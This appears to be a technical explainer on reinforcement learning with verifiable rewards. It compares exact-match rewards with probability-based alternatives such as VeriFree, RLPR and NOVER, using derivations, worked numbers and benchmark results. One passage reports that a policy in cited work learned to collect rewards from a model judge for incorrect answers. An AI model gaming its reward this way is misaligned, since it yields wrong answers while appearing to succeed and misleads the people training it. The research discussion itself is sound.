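# Rewarding a language model for agreement with a reference answer, and how such rewards relate to exact match

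## Exact-match reward and the running example

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on questions that have reference answers. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer, a program compares that answer with the reference, and training makes responses that pass more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

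The comparison usually gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced it with a graded reward computed from the model's own probabilities. VeriFree is an early example, and Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) is a later one. The case for both rests partly on a proof that the new reward has the same expected value as the 0-or-1 check. How much such a proof matters depends on what the check measures and how training uses it.

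### The objective

Start with a question q. The policy π is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over what it writes. It first writes a solution s, which is the reasoning text, and then an answer a. Since the model writes from left to right, the probability of the pair splits in two:

π(s, a|q) = π(s|q) · π(a|s, q)

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026), which introduced CER, illustrates the split between solution and answer with the equation 2x + 3 = 7. The solution subtracts 3, divides by 2 and ends with "the value of x is"; the answer a is the string "2". The reference answer a* in the training data is also "2". The exact-match reward R is 1 if a and a* are the same string and 0 otherwise.

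Averaged over everything the policy might write, R is simply the chance of a match. Summing over all solutions s gives

E[R] = Σ π(s|q) · π(a*|s, q) = π(a*|q)

This is the exact-match probability, and the aim of training is to raise it, on average, across the questions in the dataset.

As a running example, suppose that for some question the policy can write only two solutions, s1 and s2, and picks each with probability 0.5. After s1, it answers a* with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After s2, it answers a* with probability 0.2 and c with probability 0.8.

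| Solution | Answer | Probability of the pair | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a* | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 |
| s1 | b | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 |
| s2 | a* | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 |
| s2 | c | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 |

The exact-match probability is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A real policy can generate too many solutions to list in such a table, so training must rely on samples.

### The policy gradient

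To raise the 0.4, the training program needs its gradient: the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise it fastest. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π · ∇ log π, turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients, which samples can estimate:

∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇ log π(s, a|q) ]

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE (1992) is the algorithm that follows sampled estimates of it. The log-probability of the pair is the log-probability of the solution plus that of the answer given the solution, so a match makes both the solution and the answer after it more likely, while a miss contributes nothing to the estimate.

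Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with a 0-or-1 reward, plain REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer. Other popular algorithms do so on an increasing function of that probability. GRPO, the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1, divides rewards by their standard deviation, and Davis and Recht show that it comes close to gradient ascent on the arcsine of the probability's square root. This transformation does not change the optimum for a single question. Over many questions, it shifts training effort between easy and hard ones, and an equality proved for the average probability does not necessarily hold for the average of the transformed probabilities.

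We can work out the gradient in the example by hand. Suppose the policy has three parameters, each a log-odds, meaning the logarithm of one probability divided by its alternative. The first compares s1 with s2, the second compares a* with b after s1, and the third compares a* with c after s2. The derivative of log π(s, a|q) with respect to the first parameter is +0.5 when the solution is s1 and −0.5 when it is s2. Only the two matching rows of the table contribute to the gradient, so its first entry is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10. The second is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the third is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Exact match therefore pushes the policy towards s1, and towards a* after either solution. A replacement reward that trains the policy in the same way must reproduce these three numbers.

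In practice, the training program samples a group of several solutions and answers to the same question. Xiao and colleagues sample 16 and use REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested on language models. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other samples in the group from each sample's reward. Because the other samples are independent of that sample, the subtraction reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. If a group of four in the example has the answers a*, b, c, c, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become 1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3.

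If all four miss or all four match, every entry is 0 and the group has no effect. In the example, this happens to about 16% of groups of four. For a question that the policy gets right once in a hundred tries, it happens to 85% of groups of 16. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give this as one of their main reasons for wanting a finer-grained reward, since the questions whose groups have no effect are often the hard ones.

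### Where matching strings fails

An answer can be correct without exactly matching the reference string. The VeriFree paper, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses = for answers that are the same string and ≡ for answers that have the same meaning. If the reference answer is "8/5", then "1.6" has the same meaning but is a different string. Users care about semantic correctness, and exact match is a proxy for it.

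In mathematics, rule-based verifiers accept some correct answers that exact match would reject. These programs standardise the format of both answers, and sometimes do algebra on them, before comparing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that more than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct. But the verifiers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and that share grew as the models being tested got stronger. They may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. On general science questions, they recognised fewer than 60% of correct answers.

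Some of the failures have more mundane causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and tested four widely used verifier set-ups on them. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one set-up, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures; it could reject a correct expression because of a full stop at the end. Better programming could fix most of these failures.

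It could not fix answers in prose. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and 45.4% of the questions drawn from many subjects, had a single-term numerical answer that rules can check. Reference answers in their school mathematics test sets averaged between 34 and 54 words, against about one word in GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. No list of rules covers all the ways to rephrase a sentence of that length. Rephrasing is a problem even when the reference answer is one word. To the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No", a policy that Xiao and colleagues were training gave 16 answers in ten different wordings, nearly all of which meant no. Exact match rewards only the bare "No".

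The other complaint is that exact match gives no credit for near misses. The same researchers' policy gave the answers 14, 13 and 94 when asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1000 end in the digit 3. The reference answer is 14, so exact match gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Xiao and colleagues think 13 deserves some credit for being close. This is less obvious than the case for crediting reworded answers, because 13 is still wrong, and the distance between two numbers is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning behind them. The argument for partial credit is stronger for long answers that get some of the content right.

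Strictness has an advantage, though. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that wrongful rejections slow learning and somewhat lower final accuracy, whereas wrongful acceptances can ruin a training run if the policy learns how to trigger them. A second language model acting as judge accepts more paraphrases but is also easier to fool. In one of the training runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy learned to collect rewards from a fine-tuned judge for incorrect answers. This makes a reward that needs neither rules nor a judge attractive.

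Suppose that c in the running example is a paraphrase of a*. The probability of a semantically correct answer is then 0.8, twice the exact-match probability. The policy is always right after s2 but only 60% of the time after s1, so a reward for semantic correctness would push it towards s2. The first entry of the gradient would be −0.10, whereas exact match gives +0.10 and so trains the policy towards s1, the weaker solution. If a new reward has the same expected value as exact match, that value is still the probability of one particular string, and proving the equality does not show that the reward measures semantic correctness.

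Xiao and colleagues describe CER as measuring "self-consistency", by which they mean agreement between the policy's answer and a reference answer from the dataset. Most authors use the term differently. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) use it for agreement among the model's own answers, without a reference answer. The usual reward of that kind is the majority vote, which gives a reward of 1 to the most frequent answer in the group, whether or not it is correct. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compare it with exact match in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In the running example, a* and c each have probability 0.4, so a majority vote would reward c about as often as a*. Unlike the majority vote, all the rewards at issue here require the reference answer a*.

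### Three questions for a replacement

The proofs of equal value draw on one rule of probability. A conditional expectation is an average over only those cases that share some feature: E[X|Y = y] is the average of X among the cases where Y equals y. If we sort all cases by Y, average X within each pile, and then average the results, weighting each pile by its probability, we get the overall average back:

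E[ E[X|Y] ] = E[X]

If we sort the running example by solution, the average exact-match reward is 0.6 in the s1 pile and 0.2 in the s2 pile. The overall average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, as before. The rule holds for any quantity and any way of sorting. VeriFree sorts by solution, while CER sorts by answer, which is less intuitive.

So a reward can differ from exact match on every sample and still agree with it on average. The two are value-equivalent if they have the same expected reward under every policy. Agreement under one policy isn't enough, because a constant reward of 0.4 has the same average as exact match in the example, but the averages would differ if the policy's probability of matching the reference changed.

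Whether two rewards train a policy alike is a separate matter. They are gradient-equivalent if they give the same expected training update. It is tempting to think that this follows from value equivalence, since equal functions have equal gradients. For exact match the reasoning would be sound, because R depends only on the two strings. A reward built from the policy's own probabilities changes whenever the policy does, and the gradient of its average gains a second term:

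∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇ log π(s, a|q) ] + E[ ∇R ]

Many training programs leave out the second term. They compute the reward, treat it as a fixed number and differentiate only the rest, which makes it a detached reward. As an extreme case, suppose every answer, good or bad, receives a reward equal to the policy's current exact-match probability. The expected reward is then π(a*|q) under every policy, so value equivalence is perfect. But the whole gradient is in the omitted term. Every sample in a group receives the same reward of 0.4, RLOO subtracts 0.4 from each, and the detached reward never changes the policy.

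Two rewards can have the same expected update, but if individual updates vary more under one of them, training with it needs more samples to find the same direction. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree has lower variance, in addition to equal value and equal gradient, assuming throughout that only one answer string is correct. In the running example, a single sample under exact match, before any baseline, gives a first gradient entry of +0.5 with probability 0.3, −0.5 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.10, as before, and the standard deviation is 0.30, three times as large.

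## VeriFree: the probability of the reference answer after a solution

Zhou and colleagues posted VeriFree in May 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. The policy writes a solution s to a question q, followed by an answer. The training program replaces that answer with the reference answer a* and computes the probability that the policy assigns to it after s. That probability, π(a*|s, q), is the reward.

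The probability of the reference answer takes little computation. The text already exists, so a single pass through the network gives the probability of every token (a short chunk of text that a language model reads or writes) in the answer. No second model is needed in memory to judge answers.

### From exact match to a probability

The derivation starts from the expected exact-match reward and takes the average in two stages, first over the answer and then over the solution. Write 1{a = a*} for the exact-match reward, E_s for an average over solutions sampled from π(s|q), and E_a for an average over answers sampled from π(a|s, q) with the solution held fixed. Then

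E[R] = E_s[ E_a[ 1{a = a*} ] ]

= E_s[ Σ_a π(a|s, q) · 1{a = a*} ]

= E_s[ π(a*|s, q) ]

In the second line, the inner average is written as a sum over every string the policy could give as its answer. Every term is zero except the one for a*, which equals the probability of a*. The derivation involves no approximation and works for any policy, so VeriFree is value-equivalent to exact match.

Exact match checks whether the answer sampled after a solution is the reference answer. VeriFree instead uses the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after that solution, which the training program can compute directly. In the running example, the reward is 0.6 after s1 and 0.2 after s2, and the mean is 0.4. The reward depends on the solution and not on the answer the policy writes, so a sample with solution s1 and the wrong answer b still gets 0.6.

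### A gradient in two parts

Both the probability of the solution and the reward depend on the policy's parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇ Σ_s π(s|q) · π(a*|s, q) = Σ_s [ π(a*|s, q) · ∇π(s|q) + π(s|q) · ∇π(a*|s, q) ]

Applying the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π to each of them turns the sum back into an average over sampled solutions:

E_s[ π(a*|s, q) · ∇ log π(s|q) + π(a*|s, q) · ∇ log π(a*|s, q) ]

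The first term, the solution term, is an ordinary policy gradient that makes solutions more likely in proportion to their reward. The second, the reference-answer term, works like supervised training on the reference answer, weighted by the probability that the policy already gives it. This second term equals E[∇R], which training programs omit when they detach a reward. VeriFree keeps it, so its objective and the exact-match objective are the same function of the parameters and have the same gradient.

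The running example confirms this for all three parameters:

| Parameter (log-odds) | Solution term | Reference-answer term | Exact-match gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 against s2 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| a* against b, after s1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.12 |
| a* against c, after s2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without the reference-answer term, the second and third entries would be zero. The policy would learn to choose s1 every time but would never get better at answering a* after s1, so its success rate would not rise above 0.6.

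VeriFree gives the term that trains the policy towards a* a weight of 0.6 after s1 but only 0.2 after s2, so it does little to teach the policy to state the right answer after reasoning that points to a different one. Methods that reward the log-probability of the reference answer give this term full weight after every solution.

### Why the updates vary less

Although the two methods have the same expected update, their gradient estimates from individual samples differ. When the policy writes s1, exact match gives a first gradient entry of 0.5 if the answer is a* and 0 if it is b. VeriFree always gives 0.3, the expected value of the exact-match entry. In general, averaging the exact-match gradient estimate over the answers for a fixed solution gives the VeriFree estimate.

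This kind of replacement is called Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a noisy estimate with its conditional expectation given part of the random data. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the technique as well established in reinforcement learning generally, but only starting to be used in training large language models.

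The proof that it helps takes one line. Let G be the exact-match estimate of the gradient from a single sample. By the law of total variance,

Var(G) = E_s[ Var(G|s) ] + Var( E[G|s] )

The last term is the variance of the VeriFree estimate. The term before it is an average of variances and can't be negative, so VeriFree's variance is never higher than that of exact match. For the first gradient entry in the example, the variance from sampling the answer is 0.06 after s1 and 0.04 after s2, or 0.05 on average. VeriFree removes this part, which leaves a variance of 0.04. Exact match has both parts, so its variance is 0.09, which corresponds to the standard deviation of 0.30 found earlier.

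| Gradient entry | Mean under both | Standard deviation, exact match | Standard deviation, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 against s2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a* against b, after s1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| a* against c, after s2 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The variances of the three entries sum to 0.181 for exact match and 0.061 for VeriFree. Exact match would need about three times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally well.

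The saving may be much smaller for a real policy. If the policy gives a* with probability p after some solution, the variance that VeriFree removes is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A solution often ends by stating its result, which puts p close to 0 or 1. After a solution that concludes "x = 2", for example, the policy will almost certainly answer "2", so the two rewards are nearly equal. VeriFree helps most when the solution leaves the answer uncertain, for instance because the policy could phrase it in several ways.

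### Using a group of solutions

Zhou and colleagues sample a group of eight solutions per question and subtract a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), but only in the solution term. With R_i = π(a*|s_i, q) as the reward of solution i, each solution contributes

(R_i − mean of the other rewards) · ∇ log π(s_i|q) + R_i · ∇ log π(a*|s_i, q)

The asymmetry is necessary because the policy sampled the solution but not the reference answer, which came from the dataset. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when the policy sampled the text, because ∇ log π then averages to zero. If we subtracted the average reward of 0.4 in both terms, the second gradient entry in the running example would fall from 0.12 to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. The third would become 0.5 × (−0.2) × 0.8 = −0.08, so training would make the reference answer less likely after s2.

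Averaging the exact-match RLOO update over the answers, with all the solutions in the group held fixed, gives the same formula. The variance guarantee therefore holds for groups as well as single samples. It does not automatically hold for GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and averaging the exact-match estimate over the answers then no longer gives exactly the VeriFree estimate.

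Suppose that in the earlier group of four, with answers a*, b, c and c, the first two answers came from s1 and the last two from s2. Exact match with RLOO gives 1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3, so one copy of s1 pushes the policy towards that solution and the other pushes it away. VeriFree's rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, which become +0.27 for both copies of s1 and −0.27 for both copies of s2 after the RLOO subtraction.

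Groups in which no answer matches the reference have no effect under exact match, but VeriFree gets some signal from nearly all of them. The expected update is still the same, so hard questions get small, steady updates instead of rare, large ones, with no increase in their overall effect.

When Zhou and colleagues trained their smallest model without the RLOO baseline, its accuracy was lower throughout training and ended more than 3% below that of the full method.

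### Joining the solution to the reference answer

The derivation treats the solution and the answer as separate strings, but a language model produces a single sequence of tokens, so the training program has to determine where to split it.

In Zhou and colleagues' prompt format, the policy puts its final answer between an opening tag, `<answer>`, and a closing tag. Cutting just after the opening tag can cause a problem, because a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may merge the tag's last bracket with whatever follows it. The bracket can then belong to one token before the policy's own answer and a different token before the reference answer. After the reference answer is swapped in, the training program would compute probabilities and gradients for a sequence that the policy didn't generate. The derivation assumes that solutions are samples from the current policy, which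 would no longer be quite true.

To fix this, Zhou and colleagues cut one character earlier, before the last bracket. Standard vocabularies contain no token with the letter "r" followed by that bracket, so a token boundary always falls there. The solution keeps exactly the tokens that the policy sampled, and the bracket goes with the answer. The program can also stop generation at that point, before the model produces an answer. Zhou and colleagues considered marking the boundary with special tokens, but a base model has never seen such tokens in pretraining, and they could harm its performance.

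The smallest model learned less well with the obvious cut, and its training became unstable. The cut doesn't change the reward formula, but the equivalence with exact match holds only if the program evaluates the text the policy actually wrote.

### More than one correct string

VeriFree has the same expected value as exact match whether or not answers other than the reference are correct. Zhou and colleagues also equate VeriFree with a verifier that checks meaning, but only by assuming that a single string is correct.

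Let C be the set of all strings that mean the same as a*, including a* itself. After a solution s, the probability of a semantically correct answer is

Σ_{a in C} π(a|s, q) ≥ π(a*|s, q)

because a* is one of the strings in the sum and the others can only add to it. Averaging over solutions preserves the inequality. VeriFree's expected reward is therefore at most the probability of semantic correctness, and the two are equal only if the policy never writes any other correct string.

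Suppose the reference answer is "8/5" and, after one solution, the policy writes "8/5" with probability 0.5, "1.6" with probability 0.4 and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. The policy is right 90% of the time, but the reward is 0.5. After another solution, it writes "8/5" with probability 0.7 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. This solution gets a higher reward, 0.7, even though it leads to more wrong answers.

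The effect on the policy's answers is worse than you would expect from the low reward. Each of the three answers has a logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The table shows the gradient for each logit, with the solution held fixed, under VeriFree and under a reward for semantic correctness.

| Answer | Probability | Gradient under VeriFree | Gradient under semantic correctness |
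|---|---|---|---|
| 8/5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

VeriFree pushes the correct answer "1.6" down four times as hard as the wrong one because the policy produces "1.6" four times as often. If training continued until the policy produced "8/5" with probability 0.9 and never produced "1.6", the reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 with no improvement in correctness.

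Exact match has the same fault, since its expected gradient is the same. Gupta and Joshi therefore see VeriFree as trading the wrongful acceptances of a model judge for the wrongful rejections of exact match. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that methods of this kind fit the policy too closely to the wording of the reference answers.

The references don't follow a single style that a policy could learn. One training question asks for the type of object whose distance astronomers measure with the period-luminosity relation. The reference answer is "cepheid variable stars", in lower case. A model trained with VeriFree answered "Cepheid variables", which is correct but would fail an exact match. The question doesn't indicate which wording the reference uses, so part of the gap between reward and correctness will probably remain however long training lasts.

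Zhou and colleagues tested whether extra reference answers would help. They sampled answers to about 12,000 mathematics problems from a model already trained on those problems, and kept those that a rule-based verifier accepted. This gave each problem a set of equivalent correct answers. They then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with VeriFree twice, once on the original data and once on the extended data. The extended data gave slightly better results on four mathematics benchmarks.

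The VeriFree paper calls the single reference a minor limitation because adding equivalent answers brought only a small gain. That result is weak evidence about questions whose answers are phrases or sentences, since mathematical answers vary less in form than prose and the extra answers included only variants that a rule-based verifier could recognise.

With several known correct strings, the variance advantage is no longer certain either. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate P, the probability of giving any of n correct strings after a given solution. One picks a correct string at random and multiplies its probability by n. The other samples an answer from the policy and checks whether it is correct. The first has a worst-case variance of (n − 1)P², and the second has a variance of at most P(1 − P). Sampling and checking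 therefore has the lower worst-case variance when P exceeds 1/n.

For "8/5" and "1.6", n is 2 and P is 0.9, so the worst-case variances are 0.81 and 0.09. The first variance would reach 0.81 if the policy put all 0.9 on one of the strings, since the first estimate would then be either 1.8 or 0. With the actual split of 0.5 and 0.4, the estimate is either 1.0 or 0.8, and its variance is only 0.01. Using probabilities is still better in this case, but it could be much worse when a question has many correct wordings and the policy uses only a few of them. For this reason, the same research group chose to sample and check in its later experiments.

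### Results against a model-based verifier

For their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The training set had about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They kept only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens and used a larger language model to filter out poor-quality data. Each training step used 16 questions, and training lasted about 4,000 steps for the two smaller models and 3,000 for the largest.

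The main baseline used a second language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to judge whether the policy's answer was equivalent to the reference. Zhou and colleagues compared results on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and SuperGPQA, which has about 26,000 graduate-level ones. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model size | Benchmark | Before training | Model-based verifier | VeriFree |
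|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Both methods improve greatly on the base models, and the differences between them are small. On MMLU-Pro, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points from the limited number of questions alone, if we treat the models' errors as independent. Only the 1.3-point lead at 8B is clearly larger than that, and repeated training runs would add more variation. On GPQA-Diamond, a smaller set of graduate-level questions, the verifier leads by 6.1 points at 1.7B and 2.0 at 4B, while VeriFree leads by 0.5 at 8B. Overall, VeriFree seems to roughly match the model-based verifier without having to run one. Later papers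 that use VeriFree as a baseline, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, report better scores for their own methods.

At 8B, VeriFree also reached higher accuracy in fewer steps. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance of its gradient. They may be right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of variance, because the two runs used different rewards. The baseline's judge accepted paraphrases, and its reward also penalised badly formatted responses and answers whose length differed from the reference. The variance theorem compares VeriFree with exact match, which was not the baseline here.

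A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the theory. Zhou and colleagues trained the 4B model on mathematics problems, once with a rule-based verifier and once with VeriFree. The scores were, respectively, 83.8 and 84.6 on MATH-500, 50.1 and 50.2 on OlympiadBench, and 92.7 and 92.6 on GSM8K. On the small AIME 2024 set, they were 18.5 and 21.5. Nearly equal scores are expected if most answers have one standard form and the two methods share an expected gradient.

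The main results also provide limited evidence about wording, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and a policy that had learned to favor one phrasing would lose no points. Zhou and colleagues argue that VeriFree works with one reference because the pretrained model already has a general grasp of correctness, much as supervised fine-tuning on examples in a fixed style still teaches broad skills. Their results are compatible with this, but a test with free-form answers would be more informative.

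They also found that the average reward tracked MMLU-Pro accuracy during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and took this as evidence that π(a*|s, q) is a good measure of reasoning ability. But any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, and we can't infer from this correlation whether, on a particular question, the solutions with higher rewards contain better reasoning.

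Zhou and colleagues also tested VeriFree with references longer than the seven-token limit, using the 4B model and the unfiltered data from an earlier project, General Reasoner. VeriFree scored 63.2 on MMLU-Pro and 34.5 on SuperGPQA. General Reasoner's own 4B model, trained with a model-based verifier, scored 62.8 and 32.5, so including longer references evidently did no serious damage.

Longer reference answers do shrink the reward, however, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a seven-token answer gets a reward of 0.48 and a 50-token answer gets 0.005. The lower reward is accurate, since the policy would write that exact 50-token string only about once in 200 tries. But a single unexpected synonym in the reference answer can cut the product by a factor of ten or more, however good the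 solution before it. *RLPR* (2025) reports high variance and oversensitivity to synonyms even after correcting the product for length, and replaces the product with an average over tokens.

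## RLPR and NOVER: averaging over the tokens of the reference answer

Write c_t for the probability that the policy gives to token t of the reference answer, given the question, the solution and the reference tokens before t. For an answer of T tokens,

π(a*|s, q) = c_1 · c_2 · … · c_T

*RLPR* illustrates the product's sensitivity to a single token with the probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. There are three obvious ways to combine them:

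| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.18 | 0.537 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.32 | 0.550 |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.7 | 1.02 |

The first token is unlikely in both cases, perhaps because the policy would have begun with a synonym. If so, the difference between 0.01 and 0.05 has little to do with the solution, and a fivefold difference in reward is mostly noise. But if the first token carries the content of the answer, the policy is five times as likely to get it right in the second case, and the arithmetic mean removes almost all of that difference.

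### RLPR's reward

RLPR came out in June 2025, a month after VeriFree. It uses the same token probabilities but averages them instead of multiplying:

r(s) = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T) / T

Some reference answers are easy to predict whatever the solution says. To correct for this, the program computes the same average with no solution in front of the answer, r_0, and rewards only the improvement:

reward = r(s) − r_0, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

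Suppose the reference answer is "The reaction releases heat", with one token per word, and the policy gives the words these probabilities:

| What comes before the answer | The | reaction | releases | heat | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solution concluding that the reaction releases heat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.945 |
| A solution concluding that it absorbs heat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.725 |
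| No solution | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.845 |

The wrong solution has a mean of 0.725, although the policy would give the reference answer after it less than 2% of the time. The mean is high because three of the four words would be the same in the opposite answer. Even "heat" is nearly certain, because the program supplies "releases" before scoring it. After the subtraction, the correct solution's reward is 0.10 and the wrong one's is −0.12, which is clipped to 0.

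A correct solution can score just as badly. The second row could describe a paraphrase if the policy strongly preferred "emits" to "releases". The mean softens the penalty for an unexpected token, whether that token is a contradiction or a synonym.

Without the clip, subtracting r_0 would have no effect, because r_0 is the same for every sample in a group and both RLOO and GRPO subtract a group average anyway. *NOVER* (2025) proves that a no-reasoning baseline cancels in this way under GRPO's normalisation, and its method therefore omits the baseline. RLPR uses GRPO by default, so any benefit from its "debiasing" step must come from the clip, which gives a reward of 0 to every solution that is worse than no solution.

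RLPR also drops questions on which the samples' rewards barely differ. Rule-based training often drops questions that the policy always or never gets right, but a graded reward has no clear line between right and wrong, so RLPR instead drops a question if the standard deviation of its rewards falls below a threshold, which follows a moving average from earlier steps. This probably matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without a filter, a question with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 would affect the update as strongly as one with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. Under exact match, questions with identical rewards have no effect, so dropping them doesn't change the direction of the expected update. RLPR's filter drops questions that would have had an effect, so it moves training further from the original objective.

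### The link with exact match

Every c_t lies between 0 and 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor, and the smallest factor cannot exceed the mean:

π(a*|s, q) ≤ min c_t ≤ r(s)

Averaging over solutions gives

π(a*|q) ≤ E_s[ r(s) ]

The expected value of RLPR's raw score, before subtraction and clipping, is therefore an upper bound on the exact-match probability. The two are equal if the reference answer is a single token, because there is nothing to average. For longer answers the gap can be wide. If one token in a ten-token answer has probability 0 and the other nine have probability 1, the mean is 0.9 but the probability of an exact match is 0.

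In the running example, suppose a* has two tokens and the second always follows the first. The token probabilities are then 0.6 and 1 after s1, and 0.2 and 1 after s2.

| Reward | After s1 | After s2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (VeriFree) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| RLPR with r_0 = 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| RLPR with r_0 = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

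The last two rows show that the bound no longer holds after subtraction and clipping. The exact-match probability is 0.4 in every row, but the expected RLPR reward is far below 0.4 in one of these rows and above it in the other. The expected reward depends on how well the policy predicts the reference answer without reasoning, which has no fixed relation to how well it predicts the answer with reasoning.

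Raising even the raw upper bound may not raise the quantity it bounds. The mean can also rank solutions in the wrong order. Suppose one solution gives each of ten reference tokens a probability of 0.9, so the product is 0.35 and the mean is 0.900. Another makes nine tokens certain and gives the tenth a probability of 0.05, so the product is 0.05 and the mean is 0.905. The second solution gets a slightly higher reward but leads to the reference answer only a seventh as often. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) found that training on mean token probability produced fewer correct sampled answers than training on exact match or the product, though the methods performed similarly when the model always chose its most likely token.

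A looser reward than exact match could still be closer to what users want. Like the mean, the probability of a semantically correct answer is at least as high as the exact-match probability, so the mean might make up for some of the paraphrases that exact match misses. But the two need not exceed the exact-match probability by similar amounts, because the mean gives credit for words shared with the reference whether or not the sentence containing them is true.

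### What RLPR's update leaves out

RLPR multiplies its reward by the gradient of the log-probability of everything the policy wrote, including its own answer. The reward is detached, so RLPR's gradient lacks the reference-answer term that VeriFree keeps.

In the running example, the reward after s1 is the same whether the policy answers a* or b. Answering a*, which has probability 0.6, pushes the second parameter up by 0.4 times the reward. Answering b, which has probability 0.4, pushes it down by 0.6 times the reward, so the two cancel in expectation. With the raw mean as reward, the three expected gradient entries are 0.05, 0 and 0, compared with 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 for exact match.

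Leaving out the term may do little harm if solutions usually end by stating their result, because the solution then largely determines the answer. Without the term, RLPR also puts less direct pressure on the policy to copy the reference's wording, which could help with free-form answers.

Averaging is compatible with keeping the missing term. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives the full gradient for a reward equal to the geometric mean, here called g(s):

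E_s[ g(s) · ( ∇ log π(s|q) + (1/T) · ∇ log π(a*|s, q) ) ]

This has the same form as VeriFree's gradient, except that the supervised part is divided by the number of tokens. For the arithmetic mean, the supervised part would be the average of c_t · ∇ log c_t, so each token's weight would be proportional to its own probability. In the example that opened this section, the token with probability 0.01 would get a seventieth of the weight of its neighbour with probability 0.7. The update would mostly reinforce tokens the policy already expects.

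### Separating right answers from wrong ones

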